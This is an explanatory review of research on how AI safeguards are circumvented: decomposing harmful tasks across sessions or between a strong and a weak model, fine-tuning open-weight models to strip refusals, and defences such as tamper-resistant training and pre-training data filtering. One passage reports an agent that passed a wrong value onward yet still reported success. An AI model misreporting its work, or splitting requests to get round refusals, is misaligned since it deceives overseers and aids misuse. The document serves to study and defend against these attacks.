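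These results concern worst-case guarantees. To apply them, a developer would have to know what the best-informed attacker already believes, which is hardly possible outside a game. The bound also assumes that the safeguard can't see earlier chats, which isn't true of stateful monitoring.

Glukhov and colleagues compare this problem to the history of data privacy. Publishers of medical and other records once relied on deleting people's names, but researchers identified individuals from unusual combinations of the remaining details. The eventual remedy, differential privacy, adds a measured amount of noise to the data or to answers about it. This limits what anyone can learn about a single person, but makes results somewhat less accurate for everybody.

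### A strong model for the hard part, a weak one for the forbidden part

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied attackers who combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies but often does the job badly. Many harmful tasks can be split into a hard but harmless part, which the attacker gives to the capable model, and an easy but harmful part, which goes to the weaker one.

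Suppose the clocks in the country house disagree and the witnesses contradict one another. The weak model will name the thief but can't work out who was in the library at nine. The strong model readily solves that part, since it is only a logic problem. The weak model then only has to compare two short lists and name the gardener.

The main experiment used 300 programming tasks in which the finished code had to work but also contain a chosen security flaw. A strong model wrote secure code from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and a weak model then edited the code to add it. GPT-4 judged the results. In the table, the "alone" column gives the weak model's better result from two methods, writing the flawed code in one step or writing secure code and then adding the flaw.

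| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Sonnet | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

In the best-known result, Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time when combined with Claude 3 Opus, compared with about 3% for Llama alone and 0% for Opus alone. Llama also did poorly when it handled both parts of the task itself, so the gain came from Opus's code and not just from splitting the task. Opus's output met its developer's standards. An output filter would have had no reason to block secure code, and a model that refused to write it would be useless to programmers.

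Other pairs gained little. Llama 2 13B stayed between 1% and 4% whichever Claude model it was paired with. Mixtral did no better with Haiku than alone, and only 6 points better with Opus. How much a strong model helps depends heavily on the model the attacker already has.

Jones and colleagues expect this kind of misuse to grow as both strong and weak models improve. Their evidence that better strong models add to the risk is thin, since Llama 2 70B did nearly as well when paired with Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, as with Opus. The choice of weak model mattered more, although Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller 7B version.

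Pairs of models also outperformed single models on other tasks. For hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the best single model. In an image test, DALL-E 3 made an ordinary picture of a person and an older open model edited it to add nudity. The pair succeeded in 14% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of scene, while neither model exceeded 12% alone. The researchers labelled the pictures themselves, without knowing how each had been made, rather than relying on an AI judge.

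An attacker who can do the easy part by hand doesn't need a weak model. Jones and colleagues therefore think combinations of models matter most when an attacker wants to automate the work, or when models can do things that people can't. They also accept that a good jailbreak might have worked better than the pairs of models on some tasks. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages can't be applied to current systems.

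### Do better models raise the combined risk?

A stronger model gives better answers to harmless questions, which could make the pieces more useful to someone assembling a forbidden whole. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, proved a bound that connects the two:

`|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)`

Here `R` is the probability that *k* answers from the real model combine into a forbidden result. `R*` is the same probability for an ideal model that has perfectly learned the pattern of answers in its training data. Δ is the real model's excess loss, which measures in nats how much worse it predicts a typical answer to a permitted question than the ideal model does.

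The proof has three steps. First, if the model produces the answers separately, their excess losses add up to *k*Δ. Second, combining the answers can't increase the difference between the real and ideal models. Third, Pinsker's inequality converts that difference, measured in nats, into a limit on the difference between two probabilities, which introduces the square root.

With five questions and Δ = 0.01, the limit is √(5 × 0.01 ÷ 2), or about 0.16. If the ideal model's answers would reveal the thief 60% of the time, the real model's would do so between 44% and 76% of the time. Reducing Δ to a quarter of its value would halve the limit to about 8 percentage points.

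The bound implies danger only if the training data already contains the ingredients. If no document records who is left-handed, even an ideal model can't supply that list, so `R*` is close to zero and there is no reason to expect a better model to be riskier. If the data does contain the ingredients, a better model's risk must come closer to `R*`, which may be high. That risk could start above `R*` and fall toward it, so the theorem doesn't show that every improvement makes a model more dangerous.

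The bound may be uninformative for realistic answers, because Δ covers a whole answer, while developers usually measure loss per token. An excess of only 0.01 nats per token over a 100-token answer gives Δ = 1. For five questions, the bound is then 1.58, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Δ would have to be below 0.4 for the five-question bound to fall below 1.

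Refusal training deliberately moves a model away from its training data, so it could raise Δ and lower the risk at the same time. Liao and colleagues observe that a flat refusal leaves little to combine, but a partial refusal can still supply a useful piece. Safe completions could do the same, since they leave out operational detail but still give general information.

An experiment with very small models supports the basic mechanism. Liao and colleagues took 100 sets of how-to instructions, broke them into separate facts, and added only the facts to the training text. Wider models, which have more numbers in each layer, assigned a higher probability to the missing instructions. The gap between these instructions and a matched control set also grew with width, which suggests that the result isn't only due to larger models predicting most text better. Liao and colleagues don't claim that this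 makes larger models more harmful in general, and they have no data on how often people split harmful tasks in practice.

### Harms that do not split

Some harmful tasks are so easy to split that the harmful part never reaches the model. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor on AI Snake Oil, gives the example of a phishing email, which may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model isn't given. To guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email, developers would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Disinformation can work similarly when the model writes accurate summaries and the user later adds misleading context.

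The essay makes exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. As with hate speech in tool calls, the model has to produce the content itself, so a filter can catch it. Narayanan and Kapoor first included non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. Developers can still refuse to generate any nudity, because they lose far less by doing so than by refusing to write emails.

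The image experiment by Jones and colleagues shows a limit to this protection. The researchers never asked DALL-E 3 for nudity, but its ordinary pictures improved the ones the weaker model then made. Harmful content is therefore hard to get by splitting a task across requests to one well-filtered model, but splitting it across two models sometimes works. This helps the attacker most when the forbidden part is easy to add, since the strong model helps only with the rest of the task.

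A secret with no innocent uses is also hard to obtain piece by piece. If the player wants the combination of the safe in the country house, almost any question that narrows it down is recognisably about the safe, and the developer can refuse all such questions without inconveniencing anyone else. Biology and computer security are much harder to protect this way, because attackers often need to ask the same questions that students and professionals ask every day.

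## How much split tasks achieve against well-guarded models

An experiment can show that splitting a task gets past refusals only if the model refuses the whole task, and some of the early evidence fails this condition. Glukhov and colleagues took their questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. Models do refuse the requests in other popular tests, but a weak model without safeguards can handle most of those requests, so an attacker has little reason to use a strong one.

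### Hard questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues built a test that avoids both faults. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if three capable models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer, a Claude Sonnet model refused it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. The capable models agreed on 4,042 questions. Claude refused 1,227 of those, and only 50 biology questions were also hard enough for the weaker models.

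Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, served as the attacker's weak model. It split each question into parts, put them to a strong model separately, and chose an answer using the replies. It could call the strong model up to 12 times per question, the same limit as for four jailbreak methods tested for comparison. The misuse rate is the share of questions answered correctly:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split questions |
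|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting tasks clearly beat the jailbreaks on GPT-5 and o3. Its lead on GPT-4o is small enough to be due to chance, and on the other four models the best jailbreak did as well or better. GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the older models did, but its resistance to splitting improved much less. An attacker would therefore have more reason to choose splitting over a jailbreak for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o.

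GPT-5's safeguards partly worked. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts the weak model sent it, evidently because many of them still looked harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. Even with about half of the answers missing, the attack succeeded about half the time on GPT-5.

### Choosing the baseline

Someone guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so a score of 1.3% is far below chance. GPT-5 scored so low because the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The attacker is not really left with 1.3%, since anyone who gets a refusal can still guess or ask the weak model. Brown and colleagues therefore measure uplift from the weak model's own score:

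uplift = (misuse rate of the attack) − (misuse rate of the weak model alone)

Qwen2.5-7B scores close to chance by itself. If its score is 25%, splitting questions for GPT-5 gives an uplift of about 26 percentage points over Qwen alone, and splitting them for GPT-4o gives 49. GPT-4o therefore gave the attacker nearly twice as much help. GPT-5 looks more exposed only when the rise is measured from each model's direct score, which gives 49 points for GPT-5 and 32 for GPT-4o.

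Some of this uplift may not come from the strong model. When Qwen split the questions and answered the parts itself, it scored between 28% and 33%. GPT-5's answers would then account for roughly 20 of the 26 points.

As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the gain also depends on the attacker's own model. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with much larger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B:

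| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

Qwen2.5-72B did better alone than the small Qwen model with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5, though a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key, which may have raised its score. Llama gained a lot, but mainly because it refused many questions when asked directly. An attacker could remove those refusals by fine-tuning and might then need GPT-5 much less.

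Someone able to run a large open model would therefore have gained little on these questions by getting around GPT-5's refusals. Brown and colleagues note that closed models have usually been ahead of open ones by six months or more, so harder questions might still show a gap. They add that even an attacker with an equally good model could benefit from a developer's faster hardware or better tools.

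### What splitting costs the attacker

Splitting a question makes the answers worse when a model is willing to help. On ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer directly, splitting the question led to lower scores than asking it whole. The weak model may ask for the wrong pieces or combine the replies badly. Splitting helps only when these errors lower scores less than refusals would.

Attackers who are better at splitting tasks get more out of a well-guarded model. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen to split harmless exam questions, then used it to split dangerous ones. This training, combined with splitting each question into more parts, raised o3's misuse rate from 52.0% to 68.8%. The training hardly improved Qwen's own answers, so the gain came from asking o3 better questions. Published misuse rates therefore depend on the attack as well as the model, and a low rate may only mean that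 the researchers split the tasks poorly.

The test is also small, with only 50 biology questions, so each one is worth two percentage points. The answers counted as correct are the ones that three AI models agreed on. Choosing among four options is also easier than working out a procedure from scratch. Brown and colleagues made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way and found smaller gains, which they attribute partly to models refusing fewer of those questions to begin with.

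### Agents that carry out the parts

An agent can take actions for an attacker as well as answer questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents working with ordinary office software, including a database, a file store and a chat service. Nearly half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine parts, six on average. Three safety filters were shown the parts one at a time, and each labelled about 97% of the parts harmless.

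The researchers ran seven models in OpenHands, the scaffold used in the browser study by Kumar and colleagues. They gave each agent every task whole and, in separate runs, split into parts. They cleared the conversation between parts, so the agent could learn about earlier steps only from the files and records those steps had left. They counted a task as completed if the agent made every change on a checklist, and as refused if it declined the whole task or any one part.

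| Model | Whole task refused | Whole task completed | Split task refused | Split task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

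Six of the seven agents refused about nine in ten whole tasks but at most one in six split tasks. They refused individual parts even less often, because a split task counts as refused if the agent refuses any one of its six parts. If refusals were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6% refusal rate on split tasks would mean it refused only about 3% of the parts.

Both studies tested GPT-5. It failed to answer about half of the biology parts, but refused at least one part in only 9.1% of the office tasks. The attacks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a question about a dangerous pathogen is often recognisable even when split, while the steps of a fraud, as in the tool-framing study, can look like ordinary business.

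Refusals caused at most a third of the failures on split tasks. In the rest, the agent tried and got something wrong. One agent misread a reply and passed the wrong value to the next part, which ruined every later step, but still reported success. More than half of GPT-5 mini's failures began in the final third of the sequence. A human attacker who checked the results between steps could catch some of these mistakes, so the completion rates may understate what a careful person could do.

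Claude Opus 5 completed far fewer split tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and refusals explain only about a third of the gap. After reading transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the rest to overthinking. Caution may also contribute, since they count every unfinished task without an explicit refusal as an execution failure, even if the agent left out a suspicious-looking step without saying so.

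### Simpler steps or hidden purpose?

Splitting a task hides its purpose, but it also replaces one long job with several short ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B's results show that the second effect can matter. The model attempted about three-quarters of the whole tasks and completed roughly a fifth of those. When the tasks were split, it attempted nearly all of them and completed about a third. Its success rate rose even among tasks it did not refuse, probably because GPT-4o had already done the planning.

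DecompBench lacks two comparisons that would separate these effects: harmless tasks given both whole and in parts, and a weak model working on the split tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues did test a small Llama model without safety training, but only on the whole tasks. It refused none and completed none, which shows that the whole tasks are too hard for it, but not how many of the parts it could have done on its own.

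Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, came closer to isolating the effect of hiding the purpose by changing only how the model received the parts. They tested nine models on two harmful goals, one physical and one involving phishing, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of what the goal required. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time with all the parts in one prompt, 26% when the parts came one at a time in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session.

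Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the sessions were separate, so models do seem to use the earlier parts when they have access to them. But the averages combine very different results. Splitting made no meaningful difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with only two goals it is hard to tell whether those models have better safeguards or these goals happened to suit them.

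### Larger models and partial refusals

Neither agent study shows whether a better model gives an attacker more useful pieces. Liao and colleagues, whose theorem links a model's accuracy to this risk, tested this question with 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 fields. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed turned each aim into five neutral-sounding questions and later combined the replies. They varied only the model that answered the questions. Four AI judges compared the combined texts in pairs and chose the text in each pair that would give more practical help.

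In each of two families of open-weight models, larger models produced more useful pieces. The judges usually preferred results from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B to those from Qwen3-0.6B, and results from the two larger Gemma 3 models to those from the smallest. The larger Gemma models helped the attacker more even though they refused more often. Gemma 3 27B fully or partly refused 14% of the questions, compared with 5% for the 1-billion-parameter version.

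The kind of refusal also mattered. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the questions outright but partly refused 19.2%, declining while still giving some relevant information. It remained among the most useful models to the attacker. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11.1% outright and did worse than the larger Qwen and Gemma models, probably in part because an outright refusal leaves the attacker nothing to combine. If its refusals fell at random, about 44% of the aims would have lost at least one of their five answers.

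The result gives some support to the concern that safe completions could also leak useful pieces. But GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-Chat differ in many ways besides refusal style, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. A cleaner test would train two versions of the same model, one in each style, and give both the same split tasks.

The judging is a weak point in this study. When GPT-5.2 was compared with Qwen3-32B, all four judges picked the same winner for only 20.5% of the aims, and no human expert checked the results. Liao and colleagues also had AI judges score each text separately from 0 to 1. Even the tiny Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.85, which suggests the judges rewarded text for sounding convincing and specific, whether or not it would work. The study did not compare splitting with asking directly, so it can rank models as sources of pieces but can't measure uplift.

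### From benchmark scores to real uplift

One objection to all these results is that an attacker could find the same information with a web search. The benchmark by Brown and colleagues doesn't test this, because its baseline is a weak model's score rather than the score of a person with a search engine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They also beat experts with internet access on three of the four sets that had an expert score.

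Search is not an equal substitute on tasks like these. But 89.6% of the participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. If a novice can usually get this information by asking, splitting the task matters only for the narrower range of requests that models reliably refuse.

Knowing how to do laboratory work is also different from being able to do it. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic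 sequence. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The models did seem to help with earlier stages. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people in the model group reached the step, and 68.8% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is compatible with anything from a reduction in success of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

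This result is a reason for caution in treating benchmark scores as a measure of danger. The participants could ask the models whole questions. Someone who had to split them would face the same practical difficulties, plus errors from recombining the answers.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from text. But bad advice from the models was part of the problem. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a similar conclusion from the participants' transcripts and found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If wrong advice was holding people back, the trial's result will soon be out of date.

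Tacit knowledge may not be much of a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Automation could reduce even that requirement. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build and stock it and fix some of its equipment, and Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could use such a system to do dangerous biology.

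These practical barriers hardly apply to the crimes in DecompBench. An agent that alters an invoice has committed the harmful act, and no one needs laboratory skills to complete it. DecompBench's completion rates are therefore a closer measure of real harm than the biology scores, although a real company may have access controls, alerts and staff who would notice the change.

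## Fine-tuned copies of open-weight models

Someone who can fine-tune a model can train away its refusals, so they don't need to split a task to get past them. Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so they only have to teach it to answer. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

### How few examples it takes

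In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, then gave each 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

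| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Developers had used thousands of examples or more to make the models safe. None of the test requests appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

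GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI's checks did not flag the harmful examples. Better checks would catch examples like these, but ten other examples with no harmful content raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%, and no moderation tool in the study flagged them. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. The developer of an open-weight model cannot require people who fine-tune it to add safety examples.

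### Refusals that rest on the opening words

A year later, some of the same researchers offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a stock refusal phrase and let it continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

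A base model has learned from its training text that an answer beginning "I cannot" seldom goes on to give instructions, so refusal training can succeed by changing little more than how an answer begins. Standard methods don't correct this shortcut. Human-written example answers don't start explaining a crime and then stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on its own answers. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training seldom penalises what the model would have written after a different opening.

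The same shortcut makes refusals easy to undo. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss on each token of the example answers:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to that token)

Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse to book trains, and the fine-tuning examples show it agreeing. The model gives the opening word "Sure" a probability of only 0.001, so its loss on that word is 6.9. It can already write the rest of the answer, so it gives a later word a probability of 0.5, where the loss is only 0.69. The high loss at the start produces the largest adjustments, so the opening changes first.

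Measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat fit this account. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples, the probabilities of the first few tokens changed much more than those of later tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

One proposed defense trains models to recover from a bad start, using example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. Its method suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and the models became harder to attack by supplying the opening words of their answers. But anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model's behavior on later tokens, so deeper refusals probably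 make safety training harder to remove without preventing its removal.

### Erosion by accident

Most people fine-tune a model to do a particular job. The Alpaca and Dolly results show that even training on harmless examples can weaken refusals, though much less than training on harmful ones. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may work against that training.

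Developers often fine-tune models to act as agents, using training data that consists almost entirely of examples in which the model acts. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open-weight models to use websites. They also fine-tuned those three models and two closed ones to solve tasks by writing code. All the training tasks were harmless. The table gives the web results for the open-weight models and the coding results for the closed ones.

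| Model and type of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

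The table shows two different effects, though Hahm and colleagues describe the result as a loss of safety in every model. Llama and Gemini lost most of their refusals. Qwen refused more often after training but still completed four times as many harmful web tasks, presumably because it had become better at using websites. GLM rarely refused harmful web tasks even before training. An agent can therefore become more dangerous just by becoming more skilled, and a firm that tracks only refusals would miss this.

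The opening words of a response also affect whether agents refuse. Every refusal that Llama gave in the web test before fine-tuning began with "I cannot". When Hahm and colleagues made the fine-tuned agent start each response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%. Openings found by an automated search worked better, raising refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks while lowering performance on harmless tasks by about 2 points. This helps a firm that wants a safe agent, but anyone running the model who doesn't want one can leave the opening out.

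Fine-tuning may erode a model's safety even when harmful actions are removed from the training data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared agents trained on harmful data, on the same kind of data with the harmful actions removed, and on harmless data. Their scores on general safety tests fell by similar amounts, but their scores on a general knowledge test did not fall. A firm that checks only whether its fine-tuned model still works would miss the loss of safety.

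### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If users can remove refusals, a refusal rate measured before release tells us little about what a malicious user could do with an open-weight model. OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before releasing the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

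Further reinforcement learning first brought the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to refusal rates near zero while keeping its scores on general tests. The model was then trained in biology, on specialist tasks with a web browser, and in hacking. For hacking, it used a command-line terminal and a browser to work on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

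In biology, the comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3, in a version without refusals, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

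OpenAI ran four biology tests. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the best open-weight model, mostly by small margins. Its lead was statistically clear on one test, where the original gpt-oss was also ahead. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with browsing.

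Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved little. The original model had never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. The trained model scored below o3, the only comparison model for hacking, on every test. No model could break into the simulated computer networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

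The company was assessing its own product, but one of the study's main flaws probably biased the results against the company's conclusion. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. A more serious problem is that the study measures risk relative to existing models. If ten releases in a row each improve on the last by 3 points, each step looks small, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

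The result also applies only to a model from 2025. The method is more durable. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists worst-case retraining tests before release among the priorities for open-weight models.

### Refusals built to last

A developer could instead try to make refusals survive fine-tuning. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, is meant to link harmful and useful abilities so that training the model to do harm also ruins its general performance. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removing it burdensome enough.

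Published claims about such methods have been hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only models that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

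That last condition excludes misleading successes. When it was not applied, one attack made Qwen3-8B appear very harmful even though the model's general score fell from 59% to 18%. A model that degraded may comply with a request for help with a crime but be unable to give useful help.

Every model exceeded 0.74 under its worst attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 with no added defence. TAR lowered this by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general score from about 45% to about 18% before any attack. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as those with 8 billion.

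Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore protect a firm whose training data contains a few bad examples, even if they don't stop a determined attacker.

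An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two known attacks that involve no further training, one of which removes the refusal direction. Success rates rose from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%, with TAR holding up better than SEAM. In the higher figures, a request counts as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, but ten variants chosen in advance still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. The attacks use capabilities the model already has, which neither defence is designed to prevent because both guard against training a model to do harm.

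Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge itself after training, but so far they have mostly hidden it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models treated with two methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after modest retraining. Other models recovered little, but only because the treatment had severely damaged their general abilities. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker tried enough settings.

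### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering a subject out of the pre-training data removes a model's ability to help with it, rather than training the model to refuse, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with and without material related to biological threats.

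A list of key terms flagged about 8% of the documents. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded everything flagged, including a good deal of harmless science. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

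O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

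This is the best result for any of these defences, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, far less computing than OpenAI had assumed its attacker would use. The models were also small by current standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out laboratory work. Resistance is also not guaranteed in principle. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs an example in which a model trained without a dataset recovers what it lacks in one step of fine-tuning.

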